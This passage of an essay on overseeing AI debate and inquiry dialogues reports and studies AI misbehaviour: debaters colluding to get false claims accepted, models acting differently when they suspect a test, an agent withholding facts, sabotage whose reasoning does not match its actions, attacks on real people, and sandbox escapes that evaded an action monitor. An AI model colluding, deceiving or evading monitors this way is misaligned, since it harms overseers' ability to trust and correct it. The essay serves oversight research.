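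A debate may need to go several levels deep. If Bob has a 25% chance of picking a false part at each of three levels, he catches a false claim in one debate out of 64. Running about 300 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching it, whereas checking every part could mean examining 99³, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues prove that each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does and whatever the question. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer queries.

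These theorems show that good strategies exist, but developers must also train models to use them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of such oversight should therefore centre on learning.

### If both debaters cooperate

None of these debate protocols protects the judge if the debaters work together. In each of them, the judge relies on one debater to expose the other's false claims:

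| Protocol | How cooperating debaters get a false claim accepted |
|---|---|
| Original debate | Bob concedes, or makes only weak objections |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Bob points to no faulty step, so the judge accepts Alice's result |
| Prover-estimator debate | Bob calls the false claim certain, and Alice disputes none of his estimates |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Bob always examines a part that is true |

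In prover-estimator debate, the scores would not reveal the problem. With three levels below the original question and *ρ* = 4, Alice receives 1/4⁴, or 1/256, at the start if a random draw based on Bob's estimate matches her answer. If Bob says that her wrong answer is certainly right, the draw always matches. Alice then says at every level that Bob's estimates are about right, which leaves her score unchanged. Human judgement affects the score only at the last level, where its contribution is multiplied by zero because Alice has claimed no error.

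Her total is 1/256, the same as she would get if she had given the right answer and Bob had honestly agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to tell whether training has succeeded. For a colluding pair, that score would indicate success even if every answer were wrong.

If the debaters collude, Bob loses the 1/256 that Alice gains. A zero-sum game protects against collusion in this way, because no agreement can improve both debaters' scores. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both debaters when they appear honest would remove this protection, since they could then tell lies that are consistent with each other. A very capable debater might also tamper with the software so that both debaters win.

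The protection depends on both models putting their scores above any other goal. A model with the goal of getting people to accept a particular answer might lose a debate on purpose to achieve it. If both debaters were copies of that model, they might share that goal.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Their protocols instead use a single prover, which the verifier does not need to trust. One kind works for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong, so the verifier only needs to check a random sample of the judgements. Suppose a false result would require more than 5% of the judgements to be wrong. If the prover has committed to its answers in advance, 60 random checks will find at least one error in a false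 result about 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this sort works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being correct, the verifier has to check them all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points to another advantage an overseer may have. Unlike a company that hires an outside server, the overseer controls the execution of the model it is checking.

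Even a debate that establishes the right answer can mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can influence how a person interprets truthful evidence by how they present it. The theorems concern whether a particular claim is true, not what else the judge comes to believe.

### Evidence of collusion, and copies that err alike

Evidence that language models coordinate comes mainly from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

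Experiments on cooperation suggest that models differ in this respect. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied groups of agents that repeatedly chose how much to give up for one another's benefit. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned higher average payoffs than groups of GPT-4o agents.

These models are now about two years old, and neither experiment involved an inquiry. In both, the agents could gain from cooperating. Participants in an inquiry may or may not, depending on their goals. The results therefore show that models can coordinate when they benefit from it, but not how often they would do so in a discussion about facts.

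Copies of one model can also produce the same result as a coalition without coordinating, because a sound inquiry will return a falsehood that every participant believes. In a debate, Bob may fail to point out Alice's mistake because he would have made it himself. Using one model for both sides is the easiest way to make the debaters equally strong, as Irving and colleagues suggest, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

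Collusion and shared mistakes need different remedies. Questioning participants separately can disrupt coordination that depends on messages, but copies of a model with the same false belief will still give the same wrong answer. Adding a model with different knowledge can correct a shared mistake, but that model might also collude if its interests match the others'.

A test with planted mistakes could help tell the two apart. Researchers could ask a model to review a flawed argument alone, without saying who wrote it, and then have it debate a partner who makes the same argument. If the model misses the flaw both times, it probably cannot see it. If it finds the flaw alone but says nothing in the debate, it can see the flaw and might be colluding or giving way to a confident partner, as many models do. Repeating the test with a partner it has no reason to favour would help separate those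 possibilities.

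## What an overseer gains from a dialogue with proved properties

Someone outside the group has to tell whether its members are colluding or merely share a mistake. This overseer may be a person or a monitoring program, and usually has the public record of the dialogue but not the participants' belief bases. A program can check much of that record automatically, but the overseer needs other evidence to determine whether the participants were truthful and thorough.

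### Checking the moves and the verdict

A checking program replays the transcript. Before each move, it works out which dialogue is current, what is on the query store, and what the agents have already asserted or opened, then tests whether the move is legal. At move 4 of the mammogram dialogue, when pregnancy is not on the query store, it would reject the assertion that the patient is pregnant, but it would accept that assertion at move 12. Black and Hunter consider such checks straightforward. The program could also run during the dialogue and block illegal moves, which would stop agents from disclosing private information before it becomes relevant.

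The overseer doesn't have to trust the participants' account of the outcome either, because the record determines the outcome. A program can rebuild the tree of arguments from the commitment stores and mark it again. The mammogram case is small, since its five beliefs yield five arguments, three of which are single facts, and the tree has two nodes, but larger records can take much longer to check.

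The overseer can also learn from the transcript who introduced each premise, and therefore whom to question, by finding the premise's first assertion. The final commitment stores don't show this, because when the surgeon's agent asserts an argument that uses the patient's facts, those facts join its store. By the end, its store contains all five beliefs, although it learned three of them from the patient's agent.

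Shaheen and colleagues' game already has moves for this kind of questioning, and the system can later retrieve the exchanges for a user who asks about a recommendation. Shaheen and colleagues caution that the dialogue shows only the knowledge and reasoning that the experts choose to reveal.

### Finding the premises that decide the outcome

An overseer with little time can look for the premises whose removal would reverse the verdict. A program deletes one premise from the record, recomputes the outcome, restores the premise and tries the next. These are the results for the mammogram dialogue:

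| Premise removed | Who introduced it | Arguments left about the mammogram | Is the mammogram warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | For and against | No |
| She has breast pain | Patient's agent | Against | No |
| The pain is non-cyclical | Patient's agent | Against | No |
| Pain and non-cyclical pain → mammogram | Surgeon's agent | Against | No |
| She is pregnant | Patient's agent | For | Yes |
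| Pregnancy → no mammogram | Surgeon's agent | For | Yes |

Only the last two premises are decisive. If any of the first three were false, there would be no argument for the mammogram, and the claim would still not be warranted. The overseer can therefore ignore the pain and ask one agent what evidence there is that the patient is pregnant, and the other which guideline advises against mammograms in pregnancy.

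The program can vary preference levels in the same way. The verdict is the same if the belief that she is pregnant has level 1, 2 or 3, and reverses at level 4. So the overseer only needs to decide whether the evidence of pregnancy is at least as reliable as the weakest part of the argument for the mammogram.

Removing one premise at a time can miss premises that the verdict depends on when there are several objections. Suppose the patient also had a mammogram last month, and a rule advises against repeating one so soon. If this objection is as strong as the one from pregnancy, either alone would defeat the argument for the mammogram, so no single removal changes the verdict. The program would have to remove one premise from each objection, and there are four such pairs. Searching for larger combinations soon takes a lot of computation.

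A verdict can also depend on a missing premise. In the 15-move version of the dialogue, the patient's agent withholds the fact that the patient is pregnant, and the outcome is a mammogram. The three premises on the record are all decisive, and an overseer who checks them will find them true. But the transcript shows that the surgeon's agent opened an inquiry on the pregnancy rule and received no answer. A program could list every unanswered item on a query store, add each to the record in turn, and test whether the verdict changes. Here it would, if the fact and the rule are trusted enough, so the overseer should ask whether the patient is pregnant.

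This method works only for questions that a participant has opened. If the surgeon's agent had also withheld its rule, an overseer would find no sign in the transcript that pregnancy mattered.

### Measuring thoroughness with planted facts

A tester can estimate how often participants omit facts by giving them private ones and counting how many reach the record. Since the tester knows every fact, a program can also compute the union benchmark and count invented premises. Giving all the facts to a single model, as in the HiddenBench experiments, helps separate failures to share information from failures to use it.

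Suppose a tester runs 50 dialogues with four planted facts in each, and 184 of the 200 facts come up, or 92%. If the facts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 96%. But an agent that closes a dialogue too early may omit several facts at once. If omissions in the same dialogue have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 facts provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones (200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)), and the interval widens to about 87% to 97%.

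The rate per dialogue often matters more, because one omission can reverse a verdict. If all four facts came up in 40 of the 50 dialogues, the estimate is 80%, with an interval from 69% to 91%.

Suppose that the groups reach the benchmark's verdict on 39 of the 50 tasks and a single model with all the facts reaches it on 46, a gap of seven tasks, or 14 percentage points. On nine tasks only the single model reaches the verdict, and on two only the groups do. Because both attempted the same tasks, the gap's standard error depends on these 11 tasks and is √(11 − 7²/50) / 50, or 6.3 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 points, so 50 tasks are enough to suggest a problem but not to measure it precisely.

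Showing that a group is highly reliable takes many more tests. A conclusion that depends on 20 facts requires a disclosure rate of about 99.7% per fact. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to plant about 1,000 independent facts and find no omissions.

### Models that notice the test

These estimates may not carry over to real use if models recognise a test and behave differently in it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI also published the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

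The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluators were reading that text.

A model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and it may have the same suspicion in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore treat a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use and its ability to do so as separate questions. The most important question for a planted-fact test is whether the suspicion changes how much the model discloses.

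The evidence on whether models change their behaviour under evaluation is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect.

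By contrast, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single, obviously artificial environment. The two results may also be compatible, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

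Anthropic's own tests suggest that awareness of being tested sometimes affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

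A tester can conceal the objective by planting the decisive facts among many ordinary ones and never mentioning disclosure. The tester can also measure the effect of knowing the objective by telling half the groups that the test counts disclosed facts, then comparing disclosure rates between the two halves. A third option is to sample completed dialogues from real use and compare each transcript with the files that the participants could read. This leaves no artificial scenario for participants to notice, but a person has to decide which entries in the files were relevant.

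A program can check the moves and recompute the verdict of every real dialogue, so a model that behaves well only in tests would still have to obey the protocol in real use.

### Whether structure changes behaviour

A protocol might make participants more thorough, or they might follow its rules and still leave out what matters. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how structure affects teams. It compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five Claude models. None of the teams held an inquiry dialogue, but many of their failures came from a lack of thoroughness.

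In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal, which would raise the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal.

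Each team had a project manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each setup ran about 30 times per model.

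The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not help, even with instructions to focus on safety. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A group chat helped partially with two models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it.

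To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each setup's advantage over an ordinary team these three behaviours accounted for:

| Setup | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | After accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
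|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |

Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

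This explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and all the models came from Anthropic.

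The results are still a warning for inquiry protocols, because the exhaustive strategy makes every agent equally responsible for raising whatever is relevant. The instruction to all eight programmers did much the same, and it did not work. A designer could give one participant the job of looking for missing objections and unanswered questions. Like the safety lead, this participant would have the authority to act on what it found, because the others cannot close the dialogue without its agreement.

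### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript shows what the participants asserted, but not why they asserted it or what they considered and left out. An overseer might look for this missing information in each model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents such monitoring as a unique opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, though more recent findings suggest that the opportunity is shrinking.

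Capable models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

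Written reasons may also be poor explanations of behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used invalid justifications to reason that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

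Another UK AISI evaluation examined models whose earlier reasoning included plans for sabotage. When the models continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why. A model can also be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic described such awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

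An agent's unreliable explanations matter less for the premises it asserts than for those it leaves out. If the surgeon's agent asserts the pregnancy rule, the overseer can look up the guideline, whatever the agent's reason for mentioning it. If the agent closes without mentioning the rule, the overseer has nothing to look up, and the agent's explanation for the omission may be invented. An overseer should therefore ask participants for documents and test results rather than motives. Asking direct questions outside the dialogue is also worthwhile, because Mythos 5, when asked directly, acknowledged harms that it ignored in its actions.

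Another AISI result, also reported by 凤凰网科技, shows how much a monitor can miss if it sees only actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a version without its usual safeguards and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, but an agent can withhold a fact from an inquiry just by making a legal close move.

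### Using a theorem in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A theorem can support one step of it. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a group of models reaches the verdict that its members' combined information supports. Its case might have these parts:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Every move obeyed the protocol | A program checks each transcript |
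| The reported verdict follows from the record | A program recomputes it |
| If the participants are truthful and thorough and their beliefs stay fixed, the verdict on the root matches the union benchmark | Black and Hunter's theorem |
| The participants do not invent premises | Checks against source documents, planted-fact tests |
| The participants do not withhold relevant information | Planted-fact tests, audits of real cases |
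| The formal record matches what the participants meant | People compare a sample of messages with their translations |
| The participants' information is accurate and sufficient | Medical evidence from outside the dialogue |

The theorem establishes only the third claim. It also assumes perfect behaviour, so it doesn't apply directly to a group that is thorough 80% of the time. But it applies to each dialogue in which all the theorem's premises hold. The share of verdicts that differ from the benchmark therefore cannot exceed the share of dialogues in which at least one premise fails.

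Suppose participants withhold something relevant in 20% of dialogues and invent something in 2%, and translation errors occur in 3%. Even if these failures never overlap, at most 25% of verdicts can differ from the benchmark. In the planted-fact example, the interval for complete disclosure went down to 69%, so a cautious analyst would use 31% for omissions, which raises the limit to 36%. The real figure may be much lower, because many omissions don't affect the verdict. But if the hospital needs a limit of 1%, it has to improve the participants or gather much more evidence, because proving more theorems about the protocol won't lower the limit.

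The evidence also goes out of date when the hospital changes a model or its instructions. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before deployment remains necessary but should not be the main means of control. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. For an inquiry system, this would mean repeating the planted-fact tests after each change and auditing real cases throughout.

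### What the guarantees cost

Formal dialogues are slow. The mammogram dialogue takes 17 moves to record five beliefs, and nine of them are closes. Two messages would be enough if each agent listed what it knew. The extra moves protect privacy and make the exchange easy to check, but with language models each move may require another call to a model and another translation.

The rules also prevent participants from withdrawing a premise, suggesting that an ultrasound would be a better topic, or arguing about whether a guideline deserves its preference level. People often disagree about such priorities. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues imagine someone who argues that one right takes precedence over another, and a model that asks why. They say researchers still need to develop sound and complete dialogues that include this kind of reasoning about preferences. Until then, a designer may have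 to choose between a discussion that covers what people care about and one with proved properties.

The most serious drawback may be false confidence. "Sound and complete" describes what happens when participants behave as the theorem assumes, but an overseer could mistake it for a description of the verdict. The 15-move mammogram dialogue would pass every check on its moves, verdict and premises, and an overseer who saw only those results might approve the mammogram more readily than after reading an untidy conversation. The overseer's display should therefore show the unanswered question about pregnancy next to the verdict, along with the latest measurement of how often the participants leave things out.
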